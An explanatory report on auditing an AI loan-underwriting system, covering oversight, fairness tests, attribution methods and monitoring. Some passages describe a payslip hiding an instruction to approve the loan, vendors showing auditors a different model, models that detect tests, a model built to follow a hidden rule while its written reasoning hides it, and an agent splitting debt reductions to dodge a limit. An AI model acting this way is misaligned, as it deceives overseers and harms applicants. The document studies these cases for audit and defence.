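Researchers have run similar tests on other professions. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in effect a seeded-error test, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a related experiment by Gaube and colleagues. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it had. A colleague's note might therefore mislead an underwriter as easily as one from the system.

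People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. One group switched to follow wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common. Committing to an answer first usually reduces over-reliance, so underwriters who see the recommendation as soon as they open the file might follow wrong advice more often. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not omission.

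Automation bias seems to depend heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. In seven studies, experts worked on tasks like those in their real jobs. Three of these found much weaker evidence of bias, and the other four found none. These results are encouraging for the lender, but published detection rates cannot replace a test of its own underwriters.

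### Is human oversight a real control?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, which an agency can get around by having an employee approve everything. Others let staff override the algorithm, but people often judge badly when to do so. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Police in London instead trusted the algorithm too much, judging facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

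A third group of policies calls for "meaningful" oversight, broadly defined as reviewers being able to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the evidence. Green argues that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. He concludes that these policies make faulty algorithms seem safe and shift blame from the leaders who chose the algorithms to front-line staff. He also criticises European and British guidance that treats reviewers agreeing too often with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. He thinks an agency should fix or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

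The main reply is that oversight can work when reviewers have enough time, information and authority. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child-welfare staff use when deciding which families to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The design of the task can also help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that linked "unstable income" to the relevant bank payments would be easier to check than a general paragraph about risk.

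The reply is convincing about what is possible, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular review works. The judges had the authority to overrule the algorithm and still made detention worse. Green would also keep oversight, but he wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed form works and to get public approval before using the algorithm. A seeded-error test could provide some of that evidence.

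Financial regulators have become more sceptical too. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as they used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, officials from the Bank and the FSB questioned human review as a control for generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They considered human checks of individual outputs inadequate and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. Under that approach, the lender's head of consumer credit would have to answer for the underwriters' detection rate as well as the system's errors.

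Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a person to approve everything an AI agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (reported for Reuters by Seers, 2026).

The FSB kept human oversight among the 12 practices in its October final report. UA.News' *FSB strengthens agentic AI oversight recommendations* says the report advises firms to define risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Reviewers need the capacity, authority and incentives to intervene, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026). A seeded-error test mainly measures capacity. To check authority and incentives, the lender's auditor can look at what happened to underwriters who overrode the system, including whether managers reversed their decisions and whether those who took longer over their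 files lost bonuses.

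## Testing the model directly, and what its explanations are worth

The files that the lender's auditor has read so far came from people who applied. If no applicant last year earned wages in a foreign currency, the files can't show how the system would treat one who does. They also can't show whether a man would have got a loan that the lender refused to a woman with the same finances. To find out, the auditor has to choose cases and run the system on them.

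### Recalculation, back-testing and stress cases

The simplest test is independent recalculation. Using the written specification and the applicants' original documents, the auditor writes a separate program for everything that follows fixed arithmetic, such as the ratio of debt to income and the cut-off of 60, then lists where its results differ from the stored ones. If the program used the lender's stored inputs instead of the original documents, it would leave out the same second job and reproduce the same wrong income. Even a perfect match shows only that the software follows the specification, which may itself be poor.

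Nobody can recalculate a language model's assessment this way, partly because the model may give a different answer on a second run. The Federal Reserve text suggests comparing models whose theory is hard to evaluate with other models. It excludes generative AI, but the idea still works. The auditor could fit a plain scoring formula to the lender's past loans, score the same applications with the formula and the language model, and read the files on which the two differ most. A difference alone doesn't show that the language model is wrong, because the error may be in the formula.

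Back-testing compares predictions with what borrowers later did. The December version is too new to have a repayment history, so the auditor runs it on applications from two years earlier, a period its developers did not use. This is called out-of-time testing. Suppose the lender's validators have attached an expected default rate to each band of scores, and 9,000 of the old loans now score 60 or more.

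| Score | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 156 (7.8%) |
| 70–79 | 3,000 | 90 (3%) | 94 (3.1%) |
| 80–100 | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 37 (0.9%) |

The system ranks the bands in the right order. But the lowest band had 36 more defaults than expected, and chance would typically move that count by only about 11 in either direction. The system therefore probably underestimates risk near the cut-off, where errors matter most. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. A recession or a factory closure can push many into default together, so the count could vary by more than 11.

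Back-testing can't cover refused applicants, who have no repayment record. The test may also be too easy for a language model. If the model's training text includes news from after the old applications, the model may have learned that an applicant's employer later went bankrupt, and it will predict old defaults better than new ones. The auditor can remove employers' names, or use only loans made after the training data end. However, back-testing doesn't require access to the model's code. The Federal Reserve text accepts that vendors may withhold code and methods, but still treats comparing their models' predictions with real outcomes as sound practice.

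To stress-test the system, the auditor writes rare or awkward applications and decides beforehand what the system should do with each. For example, one applicant might have no income, another might send a blank page instead of a bank statement, and a third might send a payslip with a hidden line instructing the system to approve the loan. The auditor can also submit a series of otherwise identical applications, raising the income by $5,000 each time, and check that the score never falls. The failures found this way can't be turned into an error rate, because invented cases are not a random sample.

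### Error rates by group

The auditor can repeat the back-test for separate groups of applicants, using each borrower's score, group and repayment record. Suppose that among borrowers who scored between 60 and 64, 6% of the men defaulted but only 3% of the women. The system has underrated women at that level, and some of the women it refused just below the cut-off would probably have repaid. The auditor compares borrowers with similar scores because overall default rates can differ when one group simply contains more very safe borrowers.

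By the formula for comparing two rates, the auditor would need about 745 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 6%. If the lender doesn't record applicants' sex or ethnicity, the auditor has to estimate it from names and addresses, and mistakes in those estimates will usually make a real difference look smaller.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the new text does not impose liability for "disparate impact", the unequal effects of a neutral practice. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

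The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and two organisations sued in October to overturn them, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to disparate-impact protections (Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends*, 2026). A lender that operates in several states therefore still has legal reasons to calculate these figures. It also has a commercial reason, because it turns away good borrowers if its score underrates women.

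### Changing one attribute at a time

A paired test changes one attribute and holds everything else constant, so it can show what caused a difference, which a group comparison can't. The auditor draws 2,000 men's files at random, copies each one with a woman's first name, and runs both versions through the system. The new name has to appear on the payslips and bank statements as well as the form. Otherwise the system might reject the copy because the documents seem to belong to someone else.

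| | Woman's name: approve | Woman's name: refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Man's name: approve** | 1,330 | 70 | 1,400 |
| **Man's name: refuse** | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| **Total** | 1,370 | 630 | 2,000 |

The recommendation stayed the same for 1,890 files. It flipped against the applicant in 70 and in the applicant's favour in 40. If the name made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the auditor would expect about 55 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

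(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 = 8.2

If the name had no effect, the probability (p) of a value at least this large would be about 0.004. The approval rate fell from 70% to 68.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Pairing the files made this small effect detectable. An auditor who treated the results as coming from two unrelated groups of 2,000 people each would have calculated a p-value of about 0.30 and found no clear difference.

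The auditor should say how many attributes they tested. In 20 tests of attributes that have no effect, about one will look significant at the 5% level by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% for 20 tests. The result for names would then miss the threshold, and the auditor would have to repeat the test on fresh files.

Auditors will find it hard to guess which attributes to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases in two language models on a loan-approval task. One model favoured applications with a formal tone, which few auditors would think to check. The other, which its developers had trained to reason at length, favoured female applicants. Neither model showed the other's bias. A lender that replaces its model therefore needs to repeat the paired tests, and it shouldn't assume that any bias will run in the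 expected direction.

A system can also pass the name test and still treat women worse. If women's files more often contain a career break and the system penalises career breaks, changing the name will not reveal this disadvantage. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that the rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies. Another paired test that removes the career break would show how much the break affects the decision, but not whether it is a fair reason to refuse someone.

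### Ruling out chance flips

Some of the 110 flips may have nothing to do with the name, because the same file can get a different score on another run. The auditor should therefore run the unchanged files twice before changing any names. Suppose 90 recommendations differ between those two runs, 47 in one direction and 43 in the other. Most of the 110 flips in the paired test would then probably be ordinary variation. The split of 70 to 40 would still be evidence that the name matters, because chance flips should go both ways about equally. But the auditor couldn't tell whether the name had changed the result for any particular file.

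Chance flips balance out only if the auditor treats both versions of each file alike. Suppose the auditor takes only approved applications, changes the names and compares the new results with the stored approvals. Every chance flip will then be a refusal, so even a harmless change will look damaging. The vendor may also have changed its software since the stored results were produced.

The auditor should instead select files regardless of their original result and make fresh runs of both versions, in random order and over the same period. Running each version ten times shows more clearly how the system treats an individual file. If it refuses an application twice in ten runs under a man's name and nine times under a woman's, that is much better evidence than a single changed decision.

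### When a test result applies to live decisions

All these results describe the system as the auditor tested it. To apply them to the lender's real decisions, the auditor needs evidence that the live system runs the same version with the same settings, receives similar data and is used in the same workflow.

A paired test of the model's November version is weak evidence about the December version. If the auditor tested at temperature zero and the live system runs at a higher temperature, live recommendations will vary more than the test results did. If the lender has since moved its cut-off, different applicants will be close enough to it for a small bias to change their result. Live data can also differ from test data in format, so a system that handles neatly typed test files may misread an applicant's photo of a payslip.

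The surrounding workflow is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. An auditor who pasted complete applications straight into the December model might have found that it treated people with two jobs well, but in live use the data feed dropped the second job before the application reached the model. The auditor should submit test cases where real applications enter and follow them through to the final recommendation. If an underwriter then decides the case, the test result covers only the recommendation.

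The auditor can check version numbers and settings against the decision log, and compare the spread of scores in the test with the spread in live use. A large difference suggests that the test cases or the system don't match those in live use. These checks have to continue after the audit, because systems and applicants change.

### Can a company pass the test and behave differently elsewhere?

A vendor could also break these conditions on purpose by showing the auditor one model and running another for its customers. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses a company whose live model agrees with the audited one only on the cases the auditor inspected. It concludes that an auditor who inspects a limited number of cases can't rule this out. An auditor who inspects more cases and demands more precise results leaves less room for manipulation, but doesn't eliminate that room.

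A vendor may need to alter very few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates the minimum number for a test that compares approval rates between groups. Suppose the lender's auditor submits 1,000 applications, 900 from men and 100 from women, and accepts a gap of up to five percentage points. If the true model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women, the vendor can pass by changing five refusals of women into approvals. With 500 applications from each group, it would have to change 25.

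The auditor could check some of the answers against what the live system does with the same applications. If the auditor checks 50 of the 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is about 73% if the vendor changed 25 answers and about 23% if it changed five. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the auditor would have to check about 450. A balanced set of test cases therefore helps catch manipulation as well as compare the groups.

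An auditor who can't see the live system may still have cases with known answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) counts how often a model's answers differ from the auditor's own labels, on the theory that a model altered to look fair will make more mistakes. But unaltered models also made mistakes, at rates from about 10% to 20% depending on the model and the data, so an error limit loose enough to pass all of them could also pass an altered one. In the experiments, almost all the manipulation methods could hide the original unfairness completely.

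These papers show what a determined company could do, but they don't measure how often companies do it. A milder version can happen without dishonesty if the second line reuses the same 300 test files every year and the credit department keeps adjusting the system until those files pass. Language models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it.

Unannounced tests reduce the problem. The auditor submits applications through the lender's public website at irregular times, so neither the vendor nor the credit department knows which ones to treat specially. The lender has to keep these applications out of its accounts, as it does with the seeded errors used to test underwriters. Invented applicants have no credit history, so someone has to supply a convincing one for each, which limits how many the auditor can use.

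An auditor who uses live data doesn't need to disguise it. The auditor can take 500 recent applications from the log, run them through the version supplied for the audit, and compare the recommendations with the logged ones. If far more recommendations differ than in repeated runs of the same system, the live system is probably not the version supplied. But the auditor can't change one attribute of a decision that has already happened, so live data can't replace a paired test.

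### What attribution methods calculate

So far the auditor has looked only at the system's decisions, but the lender also has explanations of them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the ability to explain or trace outputs is one factor examiners may consider when assessing a system's risk.

For conventional scoring models, the most common explanations are attributions, which divide a score among the features that the model used. Many of them rely on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) sets out how it applies to credit. If F is the full set of features, the Shapley value of feature j is

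φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score the model would give on average if it had only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in that score from adding j. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

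With two features, income stability and debt, there are only two orderings. Suppose the average applicant scores 70, and one applicant would score 62 if the model used only her income stability, 68 if it used only her debt, and 57 if it used both.

| Order | Effect of income stability | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income stability first | 62 − 70 = −8 | 57 − 62 = −5 |
| Debt first | 57 − 68 = −11 | 68 − 70 = −2 |
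| Average (Shapley value) | −9.5 | −3.5 |

The two values add up to −13, the gap between her score and the average. Income stability accounts for most of it. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) suggests using values like these to tell applicants why a lender declined them.

The arithmetic is exact, but the attributions depend on which other applicants the software uses for comparison. A model usually can't run without one of its features, so the software fills the gap with values from those applicants. If the comparison group were approved applicants with an average score of 76, the attributions would have to add up to −19. The number of subsets also grows quickly, passing a million at 20 features, so software often uses a shortcut. SHAP, the best-known family of tools, includes KernelSHAP, which works with any model, and TreeSHAP, which works with models built from decision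 trees.

LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's scores for them, and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME and SHAP measure somewhat different things, so they often disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared them on a credit-risk model and found that their top ten lists shared eight features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. On a German credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods.

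Even two versions of SHAP can give different explanations of the same model. *XALIGN* (2026) examined how a credit model used age. TreeSHAP and LIME both showed that being very young raised the model's output and several older age ranges lowered it. KernelSHAP also showed the increase for the youngest applicants but little effect at other ages. *XALIGN* recommends presenting such cases as uncertain instead of settling on one explanation.

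The order of the features matters to a lender because a refusal letter usually contains only a few reasons. The rankings in these comparisons mostly describe a whole dataset, so they don't show how often the reasons in an individual letter would change. They still give a lender good reason to choose a method before seeing its results, because otherwise it could pick whichever explanation looked best. Agreement between methods would not mean that the input data was right. They would all correctly show that the model gave great weight to the woman's irregular income, without revealing that the lender had lost the record of her second job.

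### When stated reasoning leaves out the cause

The lender's language model writes an assessment that reads like an underwriter's reasoning, but the assessment may not show how the model reached the score. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what drove the answer, and they have known for several years that it often isn't.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 by giving models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and tested newer models that reason at length before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old,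 so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

More recent work has moved from artificial hints to loan decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, models favored female applicants and formal writing, but neither preference appeared in their reasoning. The paper suggests that switching to a reasoning model may change which biases are present without making the explanations more faithful overall.

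*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) shows how much a model's stated reasoning can differ from the cause of its decision. The researchers built a model that follows a hidden rule. It receives an application for a new loan from someone who wants to pay off an old one and whose finances could justify either decision. The model approves the application only if Northgate, a bank, now holds the old loan, which it has to work out by tracing the loan through five sales. Approval would let Northgate replace its own doubtful loan with a new one, a benefit that should play no part in the decision.

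The model followed the hidden rule on every new application. In 98.4% of cases, its written reasoning used the applicant's finances to justify the decision. When the researchers changed who held the loan, the decision reversed every time, and in 96.8% of pairs the reasoning used the same finances to justify the opposite result. An auditor who read one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it. The researchers designed the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

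Reading a model's explanations for signs of prejudice is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was not strongly correlated with bias in the answers. In most cases the correlation was below 0.6.

Some unfaithful explanations are easier to spot. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found many in which the reasoning pointed to the correct answer but the model then gave a different one. At the lender, an example would be an assessment that describes healthy finances but ends with a score of 45. The auditor can search for such contradictions with little effort, and each one is worth investigating, though explanations without them may be no more reliable.

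### Testing an explanation

If an explanation names a factor, changing that factor should usually change the result. In the model's full text about the woman with two jobs, the reason given for refusal was payments from an employer not listed in her stored application. Suppose, as before, that 12 of 20 reruns of her original input end in refusal. The auditor then adds the second job, changes nothing else and runs the application another 20 times. If only one run now ends in refusal, the unexplained payments did affect the decision. If about 12 still do, the auditor should look for another cause.

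A refusal can persist after the auditor corrects the stated reason, even when the explanation is true. An applicant may have both irregular income and too much debt, either of which is enough for a refusal. Correcting only the income would change nothing, so the auditor should also test the file with both corrected. The altered file must also be realistic. If the auditor raises the income on the form but not on the payslips, the system may refuse the application because of the mismatch.

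The auditor can extend this to a sample of refusals. Suppose that improving the factor named in the explanation turns 130 of 200 refusals into approvals, while an equally realistic improvement in an unnamed factor turns only 30. The explanations would contain information about what affects the system's decisions, but they would be far from complete.

To look for omissions, the auditor changes things that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, address or writing style. If the result changes consistently and the explanation still refers only to income, the explanation has left something out. Such a test would have exposed the Northgate rule only if the auditor had thought to change the holder of the old loan.

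### The reasons that US lenders must give

For US lenders, an inaccurate explanation can also be a legal problem. Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its main reasons or explain how to get them. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the official commentary, which says these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the requirement's original purpose, which was to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions and to show applicants where their credit falls short.

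The regulation does not set a fixed number of reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. "Your score was 57" would not be enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without the words "too short".

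Small differences in how a bank words its reason for a denial can matter. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to an applicant with enough income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. "Insufficient income" would be inaccurate, and the journal suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. If an attribution tool reported only "income", the bank could not tell from that which reason to give.

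The CFPB's guidance on AI has become less settled. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms, along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says the withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of the documents. The center's entry for the 2022 circular opens with a note of the withdrawal, but its entry for the CFPB's 2023 circular does not, so a lender should confirm the 2023 circular's status before relying on it.

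*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), an unconfirmed report, describes a newer circular, 2026-03, with much the same message as the withdrawn one. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders. A compliance officer should obtain the circular itself before citing it.

Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, whatever kind of model they use, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal the regulation it interprets, and the main changes to Regulation B in 2026 concerned other matters. CFPB examiners also continue to review the risks of lenders' models, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*.

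The letter to the woman with two jobs may well satisfy the rule on reasons, because the lender did consider her income unstable and the rule doesn't require the lender's information to be right. A Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 goes further, although a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that people who receive an adverse decision from a covered system may ask for the personal data behind it, correct mistakes and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. If that law covered her application, the woman could ask for her data, see that one of her jobs was missing and have the lender correct the record.

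## Checking systems that change and agents that act

The lender may have replaced the December version by the time the auditor reports on it. Results from the sampled files, seeded errors and paired tests come from the versions that ran at the time and may not hold for later ones, so the auditor should name the versions and dates that each conclusion covers.

An auditor who ignores versions can easily miss a bad one. Suppose the missing second jobs and the broken routing rule together cause errors in 5% of December's 10,000 decisions, or 500. If the auditor draws 60 files at random from the whole year's 120,000 decisions, the chance of including at least one of those errors is

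1 − (1 − 500/120,000)⁶⁰ ≈ 22%

If all 60 files come from December, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Both samples take the same work, but the annual sample contains only about five December files. Even if one of them contains an error, the auditor sees a single error in 60 files and has little reason to connect it with the update. The December sample would contain about three errors, which might be enough to reveal a common cause.

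### Which changes call for new tests

Waiting for the annual audit would leave a faulty version in use for months, so the lender needs a list of changes that trigger new tests.

| Change | Example at the lender | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the language model | Sampled decisions, error rates by group and paired tests |
| Prompt | The credit department adds a sentence about irregular income | Scores for the same applications under both prompts |
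| Data source | A supplier renames a field | Whether stored inputs match the application forms, and whether routing rules still fire |
| Threshold | The cut-off rises from 55 to 60 | Decisions with scores between the two values |
| Tool | A new search tool picks the policy passages | Whether it finds the current policy, then a sample of complete decisions |
| User group | The lender starts lending to students | Error and default rates among students |

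The amount of testing depends on what changed. A new cut-off does not change the scores, so the auditor can recalculate old recommendations from stored scores and read only the files whose result changes. A new model can affect any decision, so the auditor has to repeat most of the earlier tests.

Before installing the December update, the credit department could have run 1,000 November applications through the old and new versions of the whole system. About 17 would have come from people with two jobs, and reading the files whose scores differed between versions would probably have exposed the missing field. However, this comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions make, because their scores will match.

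The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommends that firms consider contracts that require vendors to notify them of changes, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). But no contract covers a change in who applies, such as an influx of newly unemployed people in a recession.

### Charts and drift measures

To catch unannounced changes, the lender has to keep watching the live system. A control chart plots one figure over time, with limits that show how far chance alone would usually move it. The lender receives about 500 applications each working day and refers one in six, or about 83, to underwriters. The standard deviation of the daily count, a measure of its ordinary variation, is

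√(500 × 1/6 × 5/6) ≈ 8.3

The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, here 58 and 108. Suppose 35 of the daily referrals come from the rule about conflicting income figures. When that rule stops firing on 1 December, the count drops to about 48. The chart would probably show the problem that day, before anyone had read a file.

Charts also raise false alarms. A figure that varies only by chance will fall outside these limits about 0.3% of the time. Over 240 working days, one chart has nearly a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, and 20 charts would produce about 13 false alarms. Real applications also vary with advertising and the season, so the lender should check the limits against its own past data.

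A drift measure compares a whole distribution with an earlier one. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of applications in score band i during the comparison period, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 25% of November's scores were below 60, 48% were from 60 to 79, and 27% were 80 or more. In December the shares are 30%, 45% and 25%, which gives a PSI of about 0.013. Lenders commonly treat anything under 0.1 as little change, so this result would not concern them, even though 500 more applicants scored below the cut-off.

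The lender could have found the fault much more simply by counting the stored inputs that list a second job. About 170 do in a normal month, and none did in December. The lender should therefore track individual inputs as well as scores. Drift in either does not prove that decisions have become worse. December's applicants may really have had weaker finances, and someone has to read files to find out.

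### A test that can be read every day

Suppose the second line reviews a few randomly chosen decisions each day. It wants to know as soon as possible if the error rate has risen above 2%, so it tests the accumulated results often. Repeating an ordinary statistical test in this way makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated at ten evenly spaced points as the data build up, has about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

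Sequential tests based on betting avoid this problem. The team starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the error rate is too high. A large gain is evidence that it is. A simple version for the lender works as follows.

1. Set the highest acceptable error rate, p₀, at 2%. Set p₁, a higher rate that the team wants to detect quickly, at 7%. Set α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, at 5%.
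2. Start with wealth W = 1.
3. Draw a decision at random from those the current version has made, and have a reviewer judge it.
4. If the decision is wrong, multiply W by p₁/p₀, which is 3.5. If it is right, multiply W by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is about 0.949.
5. If W is at least 1/α, which is 20, raise the alarm. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

Suppose W has not yet reached 20 when the team finds its fifth error in the 60th file. W then jumps from about 8 to about 29, and the team raises the alarm. If the true error rate is 7%, the team checks about 90 files on average before raising the alarm.

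If exactly 2% of decisions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3.5 + 0.98 × (0.93/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. If fewer are wrong, the team loses on average. The guarantee then follows from Ville's inequality, which shows that someone who starts with $1 in a fair or losing game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore look at W after every file and stop whenever it likes.

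In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg and colleagues (2023) use this approach to compare how a system treats two groups. An imagined sceptic bets that the groups' average results differ, placing each bet before seeing the next result. A method called Online Newton Step adjusts the size of the bets using earlier results, so that the sceptic's wealth grows exponentially if there is a real difference. Chugg and colleagues also extend the test to cases where auditors change how they collect data, the averages move over time, or auditors accept a small gap between the groups. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies betting to changes in a language model's behaviour, with results that can arrive in batches.

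*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results without raising the false-alarm rate. The lender's simple version doesn't allow this. If the team switched to suspicious-looking files, more than 2% of those files might be wrong, and W would grow even though the overall error rate was acceptable.

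The simple version is also slow to raise an alarm after a long period of good performance, because W shrinks while the system works well. After 500 files with a 2% error rate, W would typically be about two millionths, and the team would need more than 400 further files to detect a rise to 7%. The team should start a new test, with W back at 1, whenever the lender changes the system. It could also restart every month to catch unannounced changes. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so a team that wants to keep the total chance below 5% over a year of monthly tests should raise the threshold from 20 to 240.

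### Checking the monitoring

The first line is well placed to run the daily charts because the credit department knows the system and can switch it off quickly. But the department also has reasons to set wide limits or explain alarms away, so the second line should approve the limits and any changes to them.

Internal audit tests whether this monitoring would catch a fault. The auditor can recalculate a month's charts from the raw decision log and compare them with the ones managers saw. The auditor can also delete the second job from every input in a copy of November's data and run the copy through the monitoring software. If no alert follows, the monitoring has failed. If one does, the auditor records who received it, how long they took to respond, and whether they could have stopped the system. The auditor should record the same details for real alerts and look closely at any limit that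 someone widened just after one.

A month without alerts is hard to interpret, because the update that renamed a field could also have broken the chart that relied on it, leaving the chart with nothing to plot. The lender should therefore retest its monitoring after every change to the system. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

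In the 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey, more firms had controls on data risks before deployment than had ongoing monitoring and review, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

### Step, action or whole task

So far the lender's system has only recommended or made credit decisions. Suppose the lender now adds an AI agent for borrowers who fall behind on payments. The agent reads a borrower's message, looks up the loan, works out a new payment plan, changes the account and writes to the borrower. It chooses its own steps and may take five or 50.

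Agents with this much freedom are still rare in British finance. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. An auditor can test most of the deployed agents the same way as the lender's credit recommendations. The lender's new agent needs further tests, and the auditor must first decide what to count.

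A step is one thing the agent does, such as reading a policy page. An action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as a borrower's account. The task is the whole job, from the borrower's message to the final result.

An agent's error rate per step can make it look better than it is. If 1% of steps are wrong and errors are independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks will contain at least one error. But some of these errors do no harm, so counting every such task as failed would be too strict. For example, an agent might open the wrong loan, notice the mismatch and open the right one.

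Reviewing an agent's actions one at a time keeps attention on what affects borrowers, but it can miss problems that arise from several actions together. For example, an agent allowed to reduce a debt by up to $500 without human approval might make three reductions of $400 in one task. Each is within the limit, but they total $1,200. Such a review can also miss cases where the agent changes an account correctly, but the borrower had only asked a question.

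The task is therefore usually the best unit for sampling. The auditor draws tasks at random and reads each from beginning to end. A task fails if the result is wrong or if any action broke a limit, and the auditor uses the actions to find out why. Drawing actions at random would over-represent long tasks, because each draw would be 20 times as likely to come from a task with 40 actions as from one with two. Actions from the same task tend to share mistakes, so 300 actions from 30 tasks give much less information than 300 separate tasks.

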